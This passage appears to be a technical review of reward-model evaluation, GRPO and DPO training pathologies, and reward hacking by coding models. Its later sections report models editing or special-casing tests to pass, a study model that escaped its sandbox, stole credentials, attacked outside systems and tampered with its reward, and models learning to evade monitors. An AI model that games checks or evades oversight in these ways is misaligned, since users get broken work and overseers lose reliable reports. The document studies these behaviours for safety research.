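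Accuracy matters more in best-of-$N$ sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal because the choice of answer depends only on the order of the scores.

### Rescaling rewards within a group

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the step that removed most of the information about penalties in the previous section. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers, only the sign of the difference between their scores remains. Scores of 0.01 and −0.01 then have the same effect as scores of 1 and −1, so low variance in the reward model's scores no longer slows training.

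Reward variance can also be low because good answers are rare, and dividing by the standard deviation helps less in that case. The formulas in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) imply that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the average update is proportional to the variance without division and to its square root with division. Other things equal, a prompt that the model gets right 1% of the time therefore produces an update about 25 times smaller than one it gets right half the time, or about 5 times smaller with division.

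Division also amplifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum error in the estimated slope is inversely proportional to the reward variance. A reward model is most likely to be wrong about answers with nearly equal scores, and division gives those doubtful judgements as much influence as clear ones. *TRiMS* (2026) therefore divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts, which makes training more stable but again shrinks the updates from groups with little spread. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), however, defends the usual division as a way to adapt the step size to each prompt.

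If all the scores in a group are equal, rescaling them gives the model nothing to learn from. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) describes a run with groups of four in which 69% of the recorded groups had no effect on the model. Scoring every right answer +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the other answers in the group, raised the final score by 45 percentage points. With groups of eight, the gain was only 4 points. This fix can't be applied to Bradley–Terry scores because they have no natural zero to separate good answers from bad.

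Razin and colleagues repeated three rows of the table above with GRPO. Different reward models worked best for Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and all four performed about equally well for Llama-3.2-1B. So the best choice still depended on the language model. But they didn't try the shrunken version of ArmoRM with GRPO, which would have directly tested whether rescaling removes the effect.

### Optimising too hard

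In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI tested what happens when a model is optimised hard against a reward model. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. As they optimised harder against a small reward model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-$N$ sampling, the change in the large model's score followed the curve $d(a-bd)$, where $a$ and $b$ depend on the small reward model. The curve peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and returns to zero at $d=a/b$, where all the gains are gone. Among the small reward models, the bigger ones led to a higher peak.

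Later work has found the same pattern without removing it. In Razin and colleagues' longer runs, ArmoRM's score levelled off sooner when training used the imperfect reward models than when it used ArmoRM itself, and sometimes fell. Reward models that did well on the public answers but badly on Pythia's own gave the worst results. With accurate reward models, the trained model usually reached a given ArmoRM score while changing less from the starting model. Developers commonly limit the damage by training for only a few epochs. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2024 that combining several reward models reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calculates how far a reward model's weights would have to change before training discouraged an answer that it now encourages, and the signal for that answer is fragile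 if a tiny change is enough.

Newer benchmarks still mostly measure accuracy, but on harder or more relevant comparisons. RM-Bench tests whether reward models can detect subtle errors and whether writing style distorts their rankings. RewardBench 2 requires reward models to pick the best answer from four instead of two. Frick and colleagues compared their benchmark with the results of RLHF training. Razin and colleagues argue that an evaluation should also include the language model the developer plans to train, since reward variance and accuracy on that model's answers depend on both the language model and the reward model.

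### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the pairs directly. It starts from the model that maximises the RLHF objective, which has a simple formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training gives the DPO loss:

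$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Direct preference optimisation needs no reward model and no sampling during training, so it is simpler than RLHF and takes less compute. But its loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers have changed relative to each other. Suppose each answer has a probability of 0.10 at the start, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

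| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.693 |
| Both fall | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.949 | **0.517** |
| Preferred answer doubles | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.659 |

The second row has the lowest loss, although the model is now half as likely to give the answer people preferred. The combined probability of the two answers has fallen by 0.149, and the loss is the same whether that probability moves to excellent answers or terrible ones.

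Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that the best model for RLHF also minimises the DPO loss, but so do many others. If you take a minimiser, multiply the probabilities of all the answers in the data by the same factor, and spread the remaining probability over the other answers in any way, you get another minimiser. In the example, halving 0.05 and 0.001 again would leave the loss unchanged at 0.517. A test that stopped after confirming that the best RLHF model minimises the DPO loss would miss these other minimisers.

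### Where the lost probability goes

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability. Earlier researchers had attributed it to small models, long answers or conflicts between training examples. To rule these out as necessary causes, Razin and colleagues trained three models, using a single prompt with one-token answers in each run. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed with it. The table shows each model's largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

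| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |

The last row is harmless, because the probability went to other spellings of the preferred answer. In the first row, training a model to say "No" made it say "Yes".

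This can happen in a model with only three tokens, placed on a line with Yes at 1, No at −1 and Never at −1.5. The model computes a number $h$ from the prompt and gives each token a score of $h$ times its position. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to 1. DPO changes $h$ in the direction of the preferred token's position minus the rejected token's. If No is preferred to Never, this difference is $-1-(-1.5)=0.5$, so $h$ increases. If $h$ goes from −0.5 to 0.5, the probability of Never falls from 48% to 17%, No falls from 38% to 22%, and Yes rises from 14% to 60%. The loss falls because No has become more likely relative to Never.

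Real models use thousands of dimensions, but Razin and colleagues proved that the same thing matters in them. What two similar answers have in common cancels in the subtraction, and the direction that remains may have little to do with the preferred answer. For longer answers they derived a measure called the CHES score. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors while it reads the preferred answer, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

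$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\|H^+\|^2,$$

and a higher value means that the model represents the two answers as more alike. The team trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. The higher the scores in a group, the more the preferred answers lost probability. Counting the edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the losses.

In the most worrying experiment, Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, had each write two answers to every request in a test set, and used DPO to make refusals more likely. Instead, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so the models were mostly trained to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". The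 training wasn't meant to make the models more helpful, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the fall. Both models are small by current standards, and the results don't show how often this happens in a developer's full training process.

### When a falling probability is harmless

DPO has often made models better at following instructions and raised their benchmark scores. Razin and colleagues take this as a sign that displacement is often harmless in such training. A user who asks for a summary doesn't need the exact wording that a rater preferred, because many other summaries are just as good.

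There are also mathematical reasons why a preferred answer may lose probability. Under the formula for $\pi^*$, an answer loses probability whenever $e^{r/\beta}$ is below its average for that prompt. If both answers in a pair fall below that average, even perfect RLHF would make both less likely. Kim and colleagues show that a DPO step can also lower an answer's probability to correct an overestimate. If people choose an answer 60% of the time and the model's probabilities imply 80%, the step lowers that answer's probability, at least when changes to one answer don't affect others. A fall in the preferred answer's probability is therefore a reason to check what the model now writes, not proof of a fault.

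### Lower loss and worse answers

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference training at least makes preferred answers more probable than rejected ones. In four open chat models, the preferred answer was more probable in only 40% to 42% of the pairs in one dataset. People tend to prefer longer answers, which have lower probabilities, and adjusting for length raised the figures to 53% to 54%. Without that adjustment, a model that optimised its training objective perfectly would typically reach 93% to 99%.

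Again, this is because the DPO loss measures change from the reference model. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693, however badly the reference model ranks it. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected answer $e^{50}$ times as probable as the preferred one, which for 500-token answers is a difference of only 0.1 nats per token. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss has to fall below 0.007 before the preferred answer becomes more probable. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO and found that, when its loss on held-out pairs was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs.

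They don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, since a model could rank pairs perfectly and still write badly. So they also tracked the win rate during training, with GPT-4 as the judge. Early on, win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. As the model moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still falling at that stage, so the usual sign of overfitting, a rising test loss, did not appear.

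Zhang and Ranganath show that DPO loss and win rate can disagree even with unlimited data drawn from the model itself. In their example there are three possible answers. People prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and A to C 93% of the time. With $\beta=1$, the results are:

| Model | A | B | C | DPO loss | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.69 | 50% |
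| First | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.69 | 51% |
| Second | 80% | 0.1% | 19.9% | 0.86 | 78% |
| Third | 60% | 7% | 33% | 0.59 | 69% |
| Fourth | 56% | 43% | 1% | 0.64 | 71% |

(The figures here for the first and second models are calculated from the paper's formulas; the paper prints losses of 0.51 and 0.78 and win rates of 54% and 67%.) The second model's loss is higher than it would be with no training, yet people would prefer its answers 78% of the time. The third model has a lower loss than the fourth, but its win rate is slightly lower and it has moved slightly further from the original.

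They disagree because the loss treats changes in the model's probabilities as forecasts of people's choices. The second model has reduced the probability of B far more than that of C, which implies that people prefer B to C only 0.4% of the time. The loss heavily penalises this very inaccurate forecast, but the error hardly affects users because the model almost never writes B.

### Repairs

Razin and colleagues prefer to fix this by removing pairs whose two answers are similar. In the refusal experiment, they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, and the refusal rate no longer fell. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the rate fell again when they kept more. Discarding at least 85% of the data is expensive if people had to label it, though computing the scores takes only one pass of the model over the dataset.

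Several other teams add ordinary log loss on the preferred answer, $-\lambda\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$, to the DPO loss. In the worked example, halving the preferred answer's probability would add $0.693\lambda$, which exceeds the 0.176 reduction in the DPO loss once $\lambda$ is above about 0.25. Adding the term also prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more.

Online DPO addresses the answers that the data leaves out. After each round, the developer samples new pairs from the current model, has people or another model judge them, and uses the current model as the next reference. If probability has moved to bad answers, they will start to appear in the pairs and lose the comparisons. Kim and colleagues recommend this approach, along with including more high-quality answers in the data. However, DPO then no longer works from a fixed dataset, which was much of its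 appeal.

Zhang and Ranganath advise developers who train with the DPO loss to choose checkpoints by win rate rather than by that loss. They consider RLHF better than DPO in theory, because RLHF optimises a form of win rate, but in their experiments it fell well short of what the theory predicted and was harder to optimise. Measuring win rate requires fresh judgements at every checkpoint, and developers often use a language model as the judge to save money. Chen and colleagues warn that such judges have biases and can fail to notice when an answer ignores the user's instructions.

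## Coding tasks: passing the tests without doing the work

Code seems easier to judge than a letter of condolence because another program can run it and check the results. Developers train coding models by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic tests. Each test runs the model's code on a chosen input and compares the result with a stored answer. In the simplest version, the model earns one point if every test passes and zero otherwise. The reward is meant to measure whether the software works. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a model earns the reward without doing the task.

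Suppose the task is to write a function that finds the largest prime factor of a number. Three tests check that it returns 3 for 12, 7 for 35 and 97 for 97. The last column of this table counts the correct answers for the 99 numbers from 2 to 100.

| Program | Tests passed | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct method | 3 | 99 |
| Correct, except when the number is itself prime | 2 | 74 |
| Returns the smallest prime factor by mistake | 1 | 35 |
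| Contains only the three expected answers | 3 | 3 |

The first three programs are what people write when they try to solve the problem, and the ones that pass more tests also give more right answers. A ranking check on these three would find perfect agreement between tests passed and right answers. The fourth program doesn't solve any of the problem, but it ties for the most tests passed.

Harder optimisation makes programs like the fourth more common. Suppose that on a more difficult task, 1 in 1,000 of a model's attempts is correct and 1 in 100 just lists the expected answers. Someone who reads a handful of attempts will probably see neither kind. But a search that runs until an attempt passes the tests will end with a list of answers ten times out of eleven, and reinforcement learning will reward the list as much as the correct program.

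*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation against a substitute gets stronger. It can rise and then fall, as it did with the learned reward models, but it can't then rise again.

### When raising one reward can lower another

Goodhart's law is usually stated loosely. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a precise version. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$. Two reward functions are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

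$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

In words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises one reward and lowers the other. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable. The second and fourth programs in the table are such a pair, because switching from one to the other gains one passed test but loses 71 right answers.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" uses the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, the reward is hackable, because the robot earns more by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If it is rewarded for the attic and the bedroom, the reward is unhackable, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

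This safe case disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, one day in ten, earns more on average than one that cleans the kitchen every day, though the owner would much prefer the second robot.

The main theorem shows that if the available policies include some policy together with every slight variation of its probabilities, then two rewards that are unhackable with respect to each other must rank all the policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many situations and at least two but finitely many actions, that every situation can be reached, and that the reward for a step doesn't depend on what happened earlier.

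The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, where the weights are the rewards. If two rewards use different weights, some small change in these frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. For the robot, the change is to clean the attic slightly more often and reduce kitchen cleaning by twice that amount. Training a language model also adjusts probabilities in small steps, so the theorem is relevant to coding models, though its assumptions fit them only roughly.

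The result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, because that set still includes slight variations of each policy. It changes if we consider only a finite set of policies, such as those that never act at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that in this case every reward has an unhackable substitute that ranks the policies differently and isn't constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in that proof, which fails when the policies' action frequencies all lie on one line.

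Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict, because it requires only that a bad pair of policies exists. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to learn a policy that solves climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would rank that policy badly. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that knowing two rewards are hackable isn't enough to predict whether training will produce a good, bad or disastrous policy.

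*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what developers see. The definition uses a base policy, meaning ordinary behaviour before optimisation. The substitute reward must correlate with the true reward over that behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the substitute gives a lower true reward than the base policy had. In the prime-factor example, the three ordinary programs average 69 right answers, and the list of expected answers gets 3.

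### Tests that only a cheat can pass

Both definitions require a measure of the true reward, which is hard to get for software. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making the tests contradict the written task. A model that follows the task must then fail the tests, so its pass rate is its cheating rate.

The tasks came from 103 hard programming-contest problems and 349 repairs to real software projects. In the "one-off" version of each task, a language model changed the expected answer in a single test. In the "conflicting" version, it added a copy of a test with a different expected answer, so that no consistent program could pass both. For the software projects, the researchers discarded any altered task whose tests the original solution or the unchanged program could pass. They had no standard solutions for the contest problems, so they couldn't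 check those.

The models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on failures. The instructions were not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off software tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the one-off contest problems it passed only 2.9% (three problems). Some models edited the tests despite the instructions, and others wrote code that treated the tested cases specially.

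The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal for contest problems and less for real software. These are cheating rates on the conflicting versions:

| Model and type of task | Loose instructions | Strict instructions | Strict, with a way to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, contest problems | 92% | 1% | – |
| o3, contest problems | over 85% | 33% | – |
| GPT-5, real software | 66% | 54% | 9% |
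| o3, real software | – | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, real software | 55% | 50% | – |

The loosest instruction asked the model to follow the specification *and* pass all the tests, so a model that cheated still obeyed the second half. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the words about passing the tests were removed. Telling the models what to do about a faulty test reduced cheating.

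The last column shows that the experiment's setup caused some of the cheating. Normally, a model that failed the tests received feedback and had to continue. When models could instead end the session by asking for a person to step in, the cheating rates for GPT-5 and o3 fell sharply, though the rate for Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

A pass is strong but imperfect evidence of cheating. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, a few attempts still passed, mostly because the model had written code flexible enough to accept unexpected cases. The measure also misses failed attempts to cheat, so a model that cheats badly can have a low measured cheating rate. This may partly explain why more capable models generally had higher rates, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

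Other evidence suggests that misunderstanding is not the main explanation for these passes, though it may also explain some of them. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited faults in scoring code, yet recognized that users didn't want this and rejected such strategies when asked about them.

### Hidden tests and large programs

Impossible tasks measure a model's willingness to cheat, but most real tasks are possible. For those, researchers can keep some tests hidden and see whether the program passes them too. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, did this for 30 large projects, from a reader for a common data format to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features that the written task already requires. The "reward hacking gap" is

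$$\Delta=s_{\text{visible}}-s_{\text{hidden}},$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests passed.

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but the hidden scores varied widely. In projects whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, the largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 percentage points. In those with more than 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, so a program could pass every visible test and fail every hidden one. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

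The team also tested what happened when the agents kept revising their programs. The typical gap never closed, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. Stronger models had smaller gaps, whereas in ImpossibleBench they usually cheated more. The two results are compatible because a strong model can complete possible tasks honestly more often and still cheat on impossible ones.

The gap can come from deliberate exploitation, as its name suggests, or from honest mistakes. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But if each feature works 95% of the time, a program written in good faith will pass about 95% of visible tests that each need one feature and 77% of hidden tests that each need five, a gap of 18 points. *Countdown-Code* (2026) therefore doesn't count a hidden failure as cheating by itself, and has a reviewer look for copied test values or fixed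 answers in the code. The distinction matters less for deciding whether the reward expresses the intended property, because either way the user has broken software that passed nearly all the visible tests.

### Cheating rates in late 2026

Gray Swan, an AI security company, published newer figures in December 2026. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker includes a test of how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

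The best models rarely cheat, so training on tests does not make cheating unavoidable. But TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that small rates add up, because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. At a rate of 0.8% per opportunity, an agent with 100 independent opportunities has a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

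Measured cheating rates depend heavily on the scenarios. On CheatBench, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate of the models covered, at 11%, and the next lowest was 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 earlier models on multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts and found rates from 0% to 13.9%, which varied with the style of post-training.

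The software that connects a model to its tools can also change the result. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, moved two models from their makers' own software to a shared system. GPT-5.4's shortcut rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71.1% to 67.0%. Rates of 4% on one test and 11% on another can therefore both be correct, but neither is a fixed property of the model.

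### What a flawed reward teaches elsewhere

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests may behave worse in other situations. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in a model trained on some of the company's real coding tasks. They first told the model about possible exploits, either in its instructions or through specially written documents. The model learned to use the exploits, and in other settings it also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users.

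They addressed this by changing the training instructions to explicitly allow exploiting the tests, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but its bad behaviour elsewhere largely disappeared, probably because cheating with permission doesn't teach disobedience. Azarbal and colleagues did roughly the reverse. They removed the instruction to pass the tests by any means before they trained the model, and it cheated more.

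In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues tried a larger version at Anthropic in August 2026. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew were open to cheating. They consider the result a plausible example of what ordinary training might produce if a developer made no serious effort to prevent cheating.

In simulated security tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its restricted computer, stole passwords and other credentials, and attacked outside systems to get an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. It would also tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the same model never made an unauthorised attack, which is good evidence that the training caused the attacks.

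Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved when there was no obvious grader. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* explains that the bad behaviour spread from graded tasks to other graded tasks. The model refused ordinary requests for help with serious harm, but might comply if it was told that it would be graded and was shown the grader.

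This bears on the disagreement between Turner and Hubinger, a co-author of the study. Hacker-Opus's written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader, so a model can come to pursue something close to its reward, at least after training on many flawed tasks. The team chose those tasks for their flaws, so the study doesn't show how much cheating is enough to cause the effect. But it gives some support to Kaplan's worry that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

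Ordinary behavioural tests barely distinguished Hacker-Opus from a safe model. A developer who wants to know what a model has learned from a flawed reward must therefore include tests where the model can see the grader and can satisfy it by doing something harmful.

### Checking the remedies

In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests from models reduced cheating almost to zero but also lowered their scores on the original, possible tasks. Read-only access restored those scores and stopped models from cheating by editing the tests, though they could still write code that recognised them. Developers can measure the effects on both cheating and scores by running the same model on possible and impossible versions of each task.

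Hidden tests stay useful only while developers keep the results out of the reward and don't use them to pick the best program. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trains models with a flawed answer checker and uses a strict one only for auditing, so a growing difference between the two pass rates reveals cheating during training.

Better specifications include clearer written tasks and tests that match them. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the source of ImpossibleBench's software tasks, after finding flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it audited. A flawed test can fail correct work, so training a model on it can favor cheating over solving the task.

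A minimiser check suits tests well because it involves looking for the easiest way to get full marks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates this by using coding agents to look for flaws in benchmarks. Buntz reports that the same team's agent scored 100% on six of eight well-known benchmarks without solving any tasks. Failing to find an exploit is weaker evidence about a benchmark than finding one, since a stronger model might still succeed.

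Many developers also have a language model review the code or the record of how an agent produced it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared such reviewers with human judgement and found that they were very effective in clear cases and that hidden tests added little. ImpossibleBench tests reviewers more strictly, because its successful cheats are already known. Reviewers caught 86% to 89% of these cheats on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on real software. They missed one because the model had described a change that contradicted the task as support for older versions of the software.

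Suppose 10 of 100 passing programs are cheats and a reviewer catches 60% of them without rejecting any honest work. Four cheats remain among 94 programs, so the share of cheats falls from 10% to about 4%. Reading the model's reasoning may not catch the rest. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites Thaman's finding that 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit written rationale, which leaves 28% without one.

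Checking by hand only the cases that an automated reviewer flags as cheating can reveal false alarms, but not the cheats it missed. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every successful cheat its automated reviewer reported, and acknowledged that the reviewer could have overlooked others. Measuring how many cheats a reviewer misses requires testing it on known cheats, or having people also read a random sample of the work it approved.

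If the reviewer's verdict is part of the reward, the model can learn to cheat in ways the reviewer misses, because those cheats still earn the full reward. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training may already be teaching models to evade monitors. A pressure check can test for this if a second reviewer, or a group of people, also checks the outputs but never contributes to the reward. If the first reviewer reports less and less cheating while the second does not, the model has learned to evade the first.
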